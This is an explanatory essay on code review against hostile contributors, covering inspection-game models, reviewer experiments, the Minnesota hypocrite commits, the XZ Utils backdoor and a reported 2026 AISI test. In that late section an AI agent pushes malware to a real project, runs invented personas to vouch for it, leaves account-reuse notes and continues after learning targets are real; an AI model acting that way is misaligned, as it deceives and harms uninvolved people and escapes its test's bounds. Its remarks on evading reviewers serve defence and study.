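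Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A contributor acting in bad faith can similarly evade a reviewer who always reads the same four places.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out when to inspect if the other party can watch the inspections and count how many are left. Suppose a project has time for one thorough audit over its next four releases, and a caught attacker loses as much as a successful one gains. By his formula, the project should audit the next release with probability 1/5. If it doesn't, it should audit the following one with probability 1/4, then the third with probability 1/3, and otherwise the last. The project can follow this schedule without knowing whether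 an attack has already succeeded. Code is easier to police than his model allows in one respect, because a merged flaw stays in the program and a later audit may still find it, whereas his inspector can only catch a violation while it happens.

Inspectors can also check some places more than others. Avenhaus points to work on arms control showing that inspection effort should be higher where a violator has more to gain. If only five of the twenty places handle card details, a reviewer who checks four of those five at random catches a card thief 80% of the time, in the same two hours. This is the most encouraging result for reviewers so far, but it assumes that the flaw is in the same place as the damage it causes. The double charge didn't fit that assumption, because it came from a routine that calculates dates.

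### What an author's word is worth

Besides the code, the maintainer of the club program had a description, passing tests and an answer about membership rules. Such things are evidence that a change is sound only to the extent that defective changes are less likely than sound ones to come with them.

Suppose sound changes pass the project's tests 95% of the time, and honest changes with a defect pass 30% of the time. When a good-faith contributor's change passes, the chance of a defect falls from 10% to 3.4%, and the best review time drops from 1.15 hours to about 36 minutes. A hostile author submits only changes that pass, while some honest changes fail and drop out, so a pass slightly raises the chance that the author is hostile, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 885. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) similarly treats inspection as a statistical test in which the party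 under inspection can manipulate the data.

An honest description lowers τ by showing the reviewer where to look, which speeds up the search. A hostile one can raise τ by drawing attention to the harmless parts. The answer about 28 February worked in the contributor's favour because a well-meaning person would not invent a club rule, but for someone trying to steal card details, inventing one is only a small additional lie.

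Some evidence is useful whether or not the maintainer trusts the contributor. If the contributor links to the clubs' published rules, the maintainer can read them. If she supplies a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, the maintainer can run it on both versions and confirm that the bug existed and is gone. But neither the rules nor the test shows what else the change does.

Reviewers already give less weight to passing tests when they doubt that a person vouches for the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with review experience whether they would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For changes described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% said they probably would if a human had written the change, and 19.7% if an AI system had. The gap may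 overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and referred to additional *human* explanation.

Rahman and colleagues explain this with the idea of cheap and costly signals. A fluent description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change, but now an AI system can write one for anyone. Respondents gave more weight to behaviour during the review. For a newcomer submitting AI-written code, 82.4% rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

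Asking questions about the code is a sensible way to tell a good-faith contributor from a careless one, who can't explain code they never read. It works less well against a hostile contributor, who may understand the change better than anyone else in the discussion and has every reason to answer promptly and politely.

### Making it costly to get caught

So far we have treated the share of hostile authors as fixed, but potential attackers also respond to the chance of punishment. Avenhaus derives a condition for deterrence in his arms control example. If a violator gains d when the violation succeeds and loses b when the inspector catches it, following the rules is better whenever the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d).

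When the penalty equals the gain, a detection chance above one half is enough to deter an attack. A reviewer who catches 20% of hostile flaws deters only authors whose penalty is more than four times their gain. An employee, who could lose a career and face prosecution, may well face a penalty that large, but someone using a throwaway account does not. If a successful attack is worth 1,000,000 and a new account takes 1,000 worth of effort to build up, deterrence requires a detection chance above 99.9%.

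A known identity can therefore save a lot of reviewing. If it lowers the chance of hostility from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the expected cost of the change falls from 1,650 to 205. This supports the usual practice of assuming good faith among colleagues, who have more to lose than strangers even if they aren't better people.

Repeated dealings work in a similar way, since a regular contributor has a reputation to protect. Legay, Decan and Mens (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, studied three large GitHub projects and found that acceptance rates rose over contributors' first 50 submissions, for example from 54.2% to 80.0% in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. Part of the rise is probably due to skill, and part is because people whose changes are rejected tend to leave. Reputation is a weaker safeguard against someone who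 builds it up in order to carry out one attack, because they don't mind losing it and reviewers have meanwhile started checking their changes less carefully.

Another option is to make strangers put up money. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that contributors post a bond with each change. Anyone who demonstrates a defect within a set period earns a reward, and the contributor forfeits the bond. This would give outsiders a reason to search for flaws and anonymous accounts something to lose. But at a detection chance of 20%, deterring an attack worth 1,000,000 takes a bond of more than 4,000,000, which nobody will post to fix a reminder email. The person who made an honest mistake about leap years would also lose the bond.

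Projects can also reserve the strictest checks for risky changes. *TrustChain-Review* (Naserameri, 2026) models review as a game between a developer, a reviewer and the platform. In its simulations, the strictest checks detected the most bad reviews at the highest cost, and applying them only to risky changes was more cost-effective. This is weak evidence, since the players follow rules that Naserameri wrote and no real developers took part. A selective policy also gives a hostile author a reason to submit something that looks low-risk, such as a date fix.

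### What suspicion costs

Avenhaus adds false alarms to his arms control example, in which the inspector accuses someone who did nothing wrong, which harms both sides. Universal honesty is then no longer stable. If everybody followed the rules, the inspector would prefer to stop checking to avoid false alarms, and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again. The inspector can solve this by publicly committing to a level of checking and sticking to it. Von Stengel finds something similar for inspections over time, where an inspector who commits to the random schedule can induce lawful behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

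For a software project, this favours a published rule over suspicion of particular people. A rule such as "Two maintainers read every change to the payment code" applies to everyone, so it implies nothing about the contributor. A maintainer who decides case by case will be tempted to skip the second reading when the contributor seems friendly, and a hostile contributor can fake friendliness.

Refusing strangers outright costs more. If one author in a thousand is hostile, a maintainer who refuses all strangers' changes worth 1,000 each turns away 999 well-meaning people to stop one attacker. Refusing is still the right decision on the invented numbers, because accepting would cost 1,650 per change. But it becomes the wrong decision if the true rate is below about one in 3,700, and a maintainer can't tell these two rates apart. If a suspicious maintainer overestimates the rate, the project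 loses useful work and never finds out, because nobody sees what the refused changes would have done.

Some contributors don't return after a rejection. Legay and colleagues found that 85.6% of Ansible contributors submitted another change after an acceptance and 73.0% after a rejection. In Rails, a toolkit for building websites, the figures were 83.9% and 69.2%. Rejection may not cause the whole difference, because weaker contributors are more likely to be rejected and perhaps more likely to give up anyway. Still, some of today's strangers will become maintainers, and the model leaves out their value. If it were included, strangers would have to impose a greater burden before refusing them made sense.

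*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) warns of this in projects that close themselves to outside contributors to cope with poor AI-generated submissions. Across 294 projects, the share of one-time contributors' changes that maintainers merged in 2025 was 18% below what earlier trends predicted. That could reflect worse submissions, warier maintainers or both. In the paper's survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 67% said they were likely to check that contributors understand their changes, and 39% said they were likely to base trust on verified identity or a member's endorsement. Checking for understanding filters out careless contributors and still lets newcomers contribute, but a hostile contributor would pass easily. Requiring a verified identity or an endorsement at least gives that contributor something to lose.

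## Experiments on what reviewers find and how their expectations change it

Experiments suggest that the time needed to find a flaw depends as much on what the reviewer is looking for as on the flaw itself. The cost model treats it as a property of the flaw alone. Researchers usually test the effect of reviewers' expectations by planting flaws in a code change, asking programmers to review it, and varying what they tell the programmers beforehand.

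### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that sign up new users of a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. If a database command fails, the program copies it into a log file, along with the new user's email address and unprotected password. The program also scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old method so fast that attackers can recover the passwords by guessing. Reviewers could spot both flaws from the code they were shown.

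The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and told everyone to take the task seriously and to assume that the code passed its tests. The first group got no other instructions. The second was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions as the second plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a tailored one with seven questions that all applied to this code.

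| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

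In the study by Braz and colleagues, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one flaw without the instruction, and 84 of 117 (72%) did with it, counting all three instructed groups together. The probability of detection therefore roughly tripled. The abstract claims that the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but the results section shows that the eight is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of reviewers who succeeded divided by the number who failed. The odds rose from 8/25, or 0.32, to 84/33, or about 2.5. Ratios of odds and probabilities are close for rare events but differ more for common ones.

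Tripling detection is still a large effect for a sentence or two of instruction. Detection of the password in the log rose about fifteenfold, but only one uninstructed reviewer had found it, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. The uninstructed reviewers who missed it most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. One said they had been looking at structure and readability, and would probably have missed the flaw anyway.

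When reviewers missed the MD5 weakness, the cause was more often a lack of knowledge. Some saw the name but didn't know the method was weak, and an instruction to think about security can't fix that. A checklist doesn't necessarily fix it either, since one participant with a checklist considered the choice of MD5 and judged it a good one. This may help explain why neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction. But with about forty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points.

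Braz and colleagues recorded how long each review took but don't report times for each group. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log, while the link between time and finding the MD5 flaw was not significant. That makes sense if reviewers find the password by searching and the MD5 flaw by recognising it. Those who found the password may also have spent some of the extra time writing it up.

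If the groups did spend equally long, the fall in the share of reviewers who missed MD5, from 79% to 39%, corresponds to cutting τ in the cost model to about a quarter. An uninstructed reviewer would have to read for about four times as long to do as well. But the instruction may have drawbacks that the study didn't measure. The researchers removed other problems from the code, so we can't tell whether reviewers who were thinking about security would have missed more ordinary bugs. They also analysed whether people found the planted flaws, not how often people objected to harmless lines.

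### Looking again after a warning

The idea for this experiment came partly from *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), in which 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines that manages employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two vulnerabilities, both of which arise because the program doesn't check what the user sends it. One was SQL injection, where the user's text goes straight into a database command, so an attacker can type something that changes what the command does. This vulnerability appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic. In the other, the program accepts a negative quantity, which benefits the user in a way nobody intended.

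In the first review, 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection (65%), but only 14 of 66 found the unchecked quantity (21%). The two bugs have similar fixes. Reviewers probably found the SQL injection more often because they had seen that attack before, while they had to imagine the other one for themselves.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again. Of the 80 people who had missed their flaw, 20 now found it: 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection and 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity.

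No group looked again without a warning, so some of the 20 might have succeeded just because they had a second try. However, the change also contained an ordinary bug, a corner case that the code handled wrongly, which 76 people found in the first review and nobody found in the second. This suggests that a second reading didn't help people find what they had missed, although they may not have bothered to report an ordinary bug when the researchers had asked about a vulnerability. Three people said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but hadn't been confident that it was a problem.

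A warning of this kind gives a reviewer more than the instruction in the later experiment does, because it guarantees that there is something to find. Real reviewers rarely get such a guarantee. Even so, 45 of the 52 people who looked again for the unchecked quantity failed to find it in 140 lines of code they could read in full. The critic under Wentworth's post relied on somebody pointing flaws out, and these results suggest that this person would have to be fairly exact.

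### How many reviewers it takes

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested how well people find planted flaws in a web application. Both teams led by Braz cite the study as evidence that manual security review is not very effective, and the later team adds that needing several reviewers per vulnerability can make it expensive and impractical.

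The detection rates from the 2022 experiment give a rough estimate of how many reviewers a project needs. If each reviewer has a chance *q* of finding a flaw and they work separately, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For the password in the log, *q* was 46% with the security instruction, so two reviewers would find the flaw 71% of the time, three 84% and four 92%. Without the instruction, *q* was 3%, and it would take 75 reviewers to reach 90%. That number is very uncertain because it depends on the one person from the bank, but telling four reviewers what to look for is clearly more sensible than recruiting dozens who don't know.

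The formula assumes that the project picks its reviewers at random from people like those in the experiment. Colleagues on one team often have the same knowledge and assumptions, so a second colleague tends to add less than the formula predicts. For example, if nobody on the team knows that MD5 is weak, ten reviewers from that team are no more likely than one to notice the problem.

### What reviewers look for when nobody tells them

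Most reviewers don't seem to have security in mind at the start. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners and interviewed ten professional developers, without revealing that the topic was security. When asked what kinds of issues they focus on during review, 9 of the 182 practitioners named security and 23 named performance. When later asked about security directly, 111 said they *always* consider it.

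These answers don't strictly contradict each other. People answering an open question may name only the first few things that come to mind, so someone who checks for security flaws might not list them. But once a researcher has raised the subject, "always" is also the answer that makes a reviewer look good. The 2022 experiment is a better guide because it tested what reviewers did. About three quarters of its uninstructed group found neither flaw.

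The interviews suggest that reviewers also miss such flaws because they leave security to others. Two of the ten developers brought up security unprompted, and seven, including one with a background in security, assumed that it was the job of another team or another part of the system. In the survey, only 21 people said that security experts review their changes, so many teams may have nobody doing that job. These reviewers were trusting their colleagues to be competent, which is different from trusting an author to be honest, but a hostile contributor can exploit either kind of trust.

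Writers behave in much the same way. Braz and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and colleagues, who asked 40 computer science students to write code to store users' passwords. Half got a task description that didn't mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The researchers explicitly asked the other 20 for a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved some level of security. Naiakshina and colleagues later found that prompting also had a significant positive effect on freelance developers.

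If nobody mentions security to the author or the reviewer, the author is likely to leave the passwords exposed and the reviewer is likely to overlook it for the same reason, so the reviewer has no natural advantage. Review would catch more if the two tended to miss different problems.

### Looking for flaws without suspecting the author

A reviewer told to look for security flaws can search carefully and still trust the code comments and the description of the change. A reviewer who suspects the author might check whether a comment is true, or ask why the change touches a particular file. Neither team led by Braz told any group that the author might be hostile, so we don't know from their work whether suspicion would have raised detection further or mostly produced false alarms.

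The planted flaws were also easier to find than a hostile author's would be. The researchers took them from public lists of common weaknesses and made sure that reviewers could find them from the code on the screen alone. Before the 2022 experiment they held 13 trial runs, partly to see how often people found the flaws, and were satisfied by the end that neither flaw was too easy or too hard to find. A hostile author who held trial runs would keep the version that nobody caught. The detection rates of 46% to 68% therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would find a flaw designed to escape notice.

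The lack of stakes could have pushed the results the other way. Participants reviewed an unfamiliar program online, and the researchers gave five dollars to charity for each completed review. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay more attention to projects they work on, where a mistake matters. On the other hand, only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and they may be more patient than the average reviewer with a queue of changes waiting. The percentages are therefore poor predictors of what happens in a real project. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, because all of them reviewed the same code with the same lack of stakes.

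### What reviewers believe about the author

Other researchers have kept the code the same and changed what the reviewer knows about its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether a piece appeared to come from a junior or a very senior colleague, and whether that colleague had used AI.

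Engineers rated code with a junior author's label as slightly worse, less readable and less secure than identical code with a senior author's label, and they rated its author as less competent. An AI label made no detectable difference to any rating. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code, and the researchers couldn't tell how many had noticed the label, which was part of a short message above the code.

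Engineers wrote about as many comments for junior authors as for senior ones, and Butler and colleagues didn't measure how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, so a lower rating doesn't show that the reviewer searched harder. Some engineers left no comments, even on buggy code, until the researchers required at least one. A maintainer who marks down a stranger's change without reading it more closely will reject more good changes and might not catch any more flaws.

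Earlier results on AI labels were less favourable. Butler and colleagues report that a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and that the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Before today's language models, Huang and colleagues found that engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than patches labelled as human-written. If familiarity explains the difference, the label will matter less as more reviewers use AI. That would make reviews fairer to honest authors, but would also remove any extra caution the label had prompted.

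Butler and colleagues also report that Terrell and colleagues found GitHub projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible, and less often when it was. The finding comes from records, not an experiment, so the two sets of changes may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that information about an author can make a reviewer's verdict worse.

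An AI label can also change how people read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants rested their eyes on labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of the jumps between resting points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

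The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to score whether reviewers found them, so we know that the label slowed reviewers down but not whether it helped them. They also mention an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers of supposedly machine-made patches looked less at the code and more at the tests. That habit would help a hostile contributor, who submits only changes that pass the tests. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues describe themselves as more sceptical of AI-written changes, but the researchers call for controlled studies of effects such as fatigue and undue deference to automation.

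Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave reviewers false reasons to trust a change. They showed 72 master's students several candidate repairs for each of seven vulnerabilities from real open-source programs. Software tools had produced the repairs, which all passed the programs' tests, though some were wrong. The students were better at identifying wrong repairs than correct ones. In a real project, such reviewers would reject some correct repairs as well as accept some wrong ones.

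The researchers then told the students that some repairs came from a tool specialised in security, and let them change their answers. This was true for one group and false for the other. The students switched to the repairs attributed to that tool significantly more often, whether or not those repairs were correct. The code hadn't changed between the two answers, so the label alone persuaded them, though professionals outside a laboratory might be harder to persuade. A hostile contributor can easily claim that a respected tool produced or checked a change.

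### Timing the writer and the reviewer

None of these experiments directly compares writing code with judging it. The teams led by Braz, Butler and Khojah all gave participants finished code, so there is no writing time to compare with the reviewing time. A direct comparison would need some programmers to write a solution while others review one for the same task, with a common standard for when each job is done. Without that standard, reviewers could finish first by approving everything after a minute.

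The detection rates allow a rough comparison of the work of judging and writing. By the earlier calculation, a project that wants a 90% chance of catching the password in the log needs four reviewers who know to look for security flaws. Judging the change then takes more work than writing it if each review takes more than a quarter as long as the writing did. At the Turing Way's limit of 500 lines an hour, 160 lines take about 19 minutes to read, or 77 minutes for four people. This figure is rough, because the participants may have read faster or slower. A programmer could easily need more than 77 minutes to design, write and test those 160 lines, and judging would then be less work than writing. If an AI system wrote them in six minutes, as in the cost model, judging would take about thirteen times as long as writing, even though everyone involved meant well.

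## Cases in which a contributor's good faith came into doubt

Reviewers in these experiments were not told that the author might be lying. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to consider that possibility after researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them deliberately flawed changes under false names in 2020. The next year, the developers reviewed several hundred changes they had already merged from the university's researchers, this time with suspicion.

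### Four patches under false names

In May 2021 the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, reported on patches (proposed changes) that University of Minnesota researchers had sent to the Linux kernel. Lu (2021), one of those researchers, quotes the report in his reply for the university, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. His group had contributed roughly 400 bug fixes since 2018, mostly as part of its research. In August 2020 it also sent five patches under two invented names. By the researchers' account, one was a genuine fix that went out under a false name because the sender had already set up the computer for the deception. The other four belonged to a study of "hypocrite commits".

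Maintainers rejected three of the four patches, replying to two within about seven hours and to the third after six days. They merged the fourth. Its author had meant to plant a flaw but misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked and accidentally wrote a valid change. The kernel developers later asked for its removal anyway, because the project doesn't normally accept anonymous contributions.

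The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. Catching all three patches is weak evidence for that, since reviewers who catch only half of such patches would still catch all three one time in eight. One of the three also copied an earlier bad patch that had inspired a conference talk, so the maintainers were unusually likely to recognise it.

Rejecting the patches also took time that the kernel developers could have spent on other work. One reviewer took the author for a beginner and explained how to correct the patch, but the author ignored the advice. The board called reviewers' and maintainers' time the scarcest resource, and described wasting the reviewer's effort to teach as especially hurtful. Review usually includes some teaching, and a hostile contributor can waste that effort even if none of their changes are merged.

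### Honest patches that looked like another trick

The researchers made their study public in November 2020. In April 2021, after seven months without submissions from them, the kernel received five new, poor-quality patches from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked the senders to stop submitting bad patches as research on maintainers. One of the researchers replied that the new patches were unrelated to the earlier study. Kroah-Hartman didn't accept this and called on maintainers to reject everything from the university. The next day he proposed reverting 190 patches already merged into the kernel. Cook (2021), in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, quotes his reasoning that the patches had to come out until somebody rechecked that each was a valid fix.

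The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) maintained that the April patches were superfluous and of poor quality but that the researchers had sent them in good faith. This is the university's own account, but at least some kernel developers accepted it. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Machek (2021) wrote that there had been no deception in 2021, yet the community was still spreading inaccurate information about the university's "bad faith" at the end of April. He asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology too. Machek later quoted Kees Cook, a board member, conceding that the wording was "sub-optimal". In the same thread, Cook (2021) accepted the university's apology and thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes.

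The suspicion was understandable, because the maintainers now knew that this group had sent them bad patches on purpose, but the code itself offered little support for it. Someone who wants a flaw to escape notice has reason to make the patch look good, so visible sloppiness is weak evidence of hostility. Still, a careless contributor and a hostile one can send the same patch. A reader commenting on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an item on the Linux news site LWN, complained that the April patches were so bad that nobody could tell them from bad faith.

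### What the second review cost and what it found

The kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits (changes already merged into the kernel). The report that Lu quotes sorts them as follows.

| Result of the second review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 349 | 80% |
| incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 | 9% |
| incorrect, but already fixed by later changes | 25 | 6% |
| no longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 | 3% |
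| older than the research group | 9 | 2% |
| removed at the author's request | 1 | under 1% |

The search for further sabotage found none, but it did find 39 commits that needed fixing. These apparently include the one deliberate patch that maintainers had merged, which the same report calls valid, so probably 38 of them were honest mistakes.

Counting the commits that others had already fixed and the one that its author withdrew, about 15% of the 435 were wrong. All of them had passed ordinary review in good faith. We can't tell whether that rate is worse than usual, because nobody has re-reviewed another group's merged commits in the same way. We also can't attribute everything the second review found to suspicion. The second reviewers had hindsight too, and a fresh reading by people who trusted the authors would probably have found some of the same mistakes.

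Suspicion extended well beyond the people responsible. Eight of the nine oldest commits dated from 2006, and developers looked at them again only because the author had used a university email address. The board reviewed commits that group members had made from other addresses, including work from before they came to Minnesota and after they left. It also described a wider unease about new contributors with free email accounts, since any of them might have been part of the study.

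No one has published the total hours, but we can estimate them roughly. One LWN reader counted 85 developers thanked in the report, and TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes Kroah-Hartman's thanks to "over 80". At twenty minutes to an hour per commit, the second review would have taken 145 to 435 hours, or roughly two to five hours per developer. That is about four to eleven hours of reading for every commit that still needed fixing. The estimate excludes time spent writing the corrections, the report and the many emails.

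The second reading may even have been worthwhile as a way to find bugs. In the cost model, an ordinary defect costs the project 5,000 and an hour of review costs 100, so finding 39 defects would save far more than 435 hours of review would cost. But many of the original patches dealt with small problems, such as a program failing to release memory after an error. If a typical mistake in them costs 500, the model has a second reading costing more than it saves. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, seems to have been closer to the lower estimate. According to a press report that an LWN reader passed on, he didn't think the affair had been a huge deal technically, though he called it a breach of trust.

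The kernel developers also had to decide what to do with the commits before rereading them. One LWN reader argued for removing everything suspicious at once, even if the suspicion rested only on association, and restoring it once somebody had cleared it. Another objected that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches. The numbers support the objection, because removing everything would have undone about nine correct changes for each one that needed fixing. Most were bug fixes, so the bugs would have come back. The researchers pointed out in an open letter, quoted in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, that the 190 patches had responded to real bugs. Kroah-Hartman's reverts eventually went through normal review, and he dropped each one whose original patch turned out to be valid.

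To restore trust, the board recommended that the university appoint an experienced developer to check patches before anyone sends them to the kernel. Companies that had sent too many weak patches have set up similar arrangements, which move some of the reviewing back to the author's side. This is a good remedy for carelessness, but it would do less against deception agreed on by the whole research group, unless the developer was willing to refuse to approve the patches.

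### A contributor who earned trust first

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, who used new names with no record behind them, the attacker in the XZ Utils case built up a record before attacking. XZ Utils is a file compression library that Linux systems around the world use, and it had one main maintainer. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) says that the attacker began by contributing harmless changes and won that maintainer's trust. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) adds that the attacker also became a maintainer and used that position to add a backdoor, a hidden way into systems that run the software.

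The XZ Utils backdoor got past code review. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer who worked on other software, noticed that logins on his test machines were using too much processor time. He investigated and found the backdoor before most systems had installed it.

The attacker's early changes looked like a good-faith contributor's work, and judged one at a time, they gave the maintainer little reason to refuse. A more suspicious maintainer would have spent longer reviewing them and found nothing, or rejected useful work. By making these changes, the attacker gained the lighter scrutiny that proven contributors get.

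The useful work was probably worthwhile for the attacker. Suppose the time spent on it was worth 100,000 and the attack was worth 1,000,000. Under the deterrence condition from the cost model, the project would need a 91% chance of catching the attack to deter the attacker, compared with 99.9% if the attacker risked only a throwaway account. Years of honest work therefore make an attacker only slightly easier to deter.

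The case is weaker evidence about how well reviewers recognise a backdoor when they look at one, because somebody who can merge changes may not need another person's approval. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that review by several people doesn't work for most open-source packages, because they have only one or two active maintainers. In hindsight, the project trusted the wrong person with merging, but that person's visible record was good when the maintainer had to decide.

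### An AI agent with two accounts

In July 2026, an AI agent invented people to vouch for its code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI was testing how well AI models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

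In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose developers had no connection to the test. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent had seen a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, and looked for a project that the machine might download software from.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first to object. He was looking for projects to contribute to when he spotted the change, and he warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, describes how the account that had submitted the change insisted it was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, agreed and pressed the maintainer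 to accept it. The agent was running both accounts. Their detailed explanations made Demir wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly, but he checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by it. The project's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons".

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. But Reuters reports that somebody had already identified the problem by the time the maintainer decided, which makes the result look more fragile. Nobody knows what the maintainer would have done without the warning. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

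The agent also imitated the professional response to feedback that many reviewers look for in newcomers. It answered an accusation of malware at length and supplied a second opinion. A human attacker can do this too, but keeping several invented people consistent is tedious for a human, while an AI agent can do it with little effort. AISI also found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents discovered and followed. A maintainer who judges an account by its past behaviour therefore can't be sure that the same author is still using it.

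It is harder to say whether the agent was a hostile contributor in the sense used so far. AISI found that it acted this way to complete the task, and that nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. According to the technical report Willison quotes, AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis, and Constantin reports that Mythos 5 had continued even after it was told its targets were real. Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment". It also found that an error in the instructions had made the task very difficult, perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. That error can't be the whole explanation, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

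None of this affects the maintainer's decision about the code, but it does affect how often other maintainers should expect such a submission. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but most of these runs didn't involve an attempt to fool a maintainer, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says that when it replayed the situation, its newer models began the same attack far less often. This is encouraging, though the company was testing its own products.

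### The attempts nobody hears about

The attackers in all three cases failed to get what they wanted, but we can infer little from this about how often attackers fail, because an attack that works and stays hidden never becomes a case. In the comments under the LWN item, one reader thought that a lone attacker who sent bad patches would simply have been banned, and that nobody would have reported it, because a ban on "John Smith" isn't news the way a ban on a university is. Another replied that most likely nobody would ever spot the patches unless the attacker published a paper about them.

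Both of them have a point. We don't hear about attacks that succeeded unnoticed, which makes the success rate look lower than it is, and we rarely hear about clumsy attempts that a maintainer quickly deleted, which makes it look higher. We therefore can't work out the number of attacks or the share that succeed by counting famous cases.

The Minnesota and AISI cases are less affected by this, because the people responsible could list the attempts. The researchers disclosed the patches in their study, and AISI reviewed the records of all 122 runs. For XZ Utils, we know only of the attack that Freund found by accident. If such accidents expose one backdoor in five, there are four undiscovered backdoors for each one we know of, but if they expose nine in ten, few remain undiscovered. A backdoor in widely used software can at least still be discovered for as long as people run it.

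The second review of the Minnesota commits is somewhat reassuring, because dozens of developers who were already suspicious read several hundred changes and found no further sabotage. But they reviewed the work of only one research group, and they could also have missed a well-hidden flaw. The board described the 349 good commits in its key as "apparently correct".

### What security practitioners concluded

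Software security practitioners have discussed these problems at meetings of the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation. Twelve attended in September 2024, 18 in March 2025 and ten in September 2025, all on condition of anonymity. The groups were small, their members had an interest in security, and the published summaries rarely make clear how many of them held a given view.

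*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants, like those at earlier meetings, found it very hard to determine intent from a single change, because a harmful change can look like an honest mistake. Practitioners at the 2024 meeting had also said that a change can look harmless by itself and become malicious only in combination with others.

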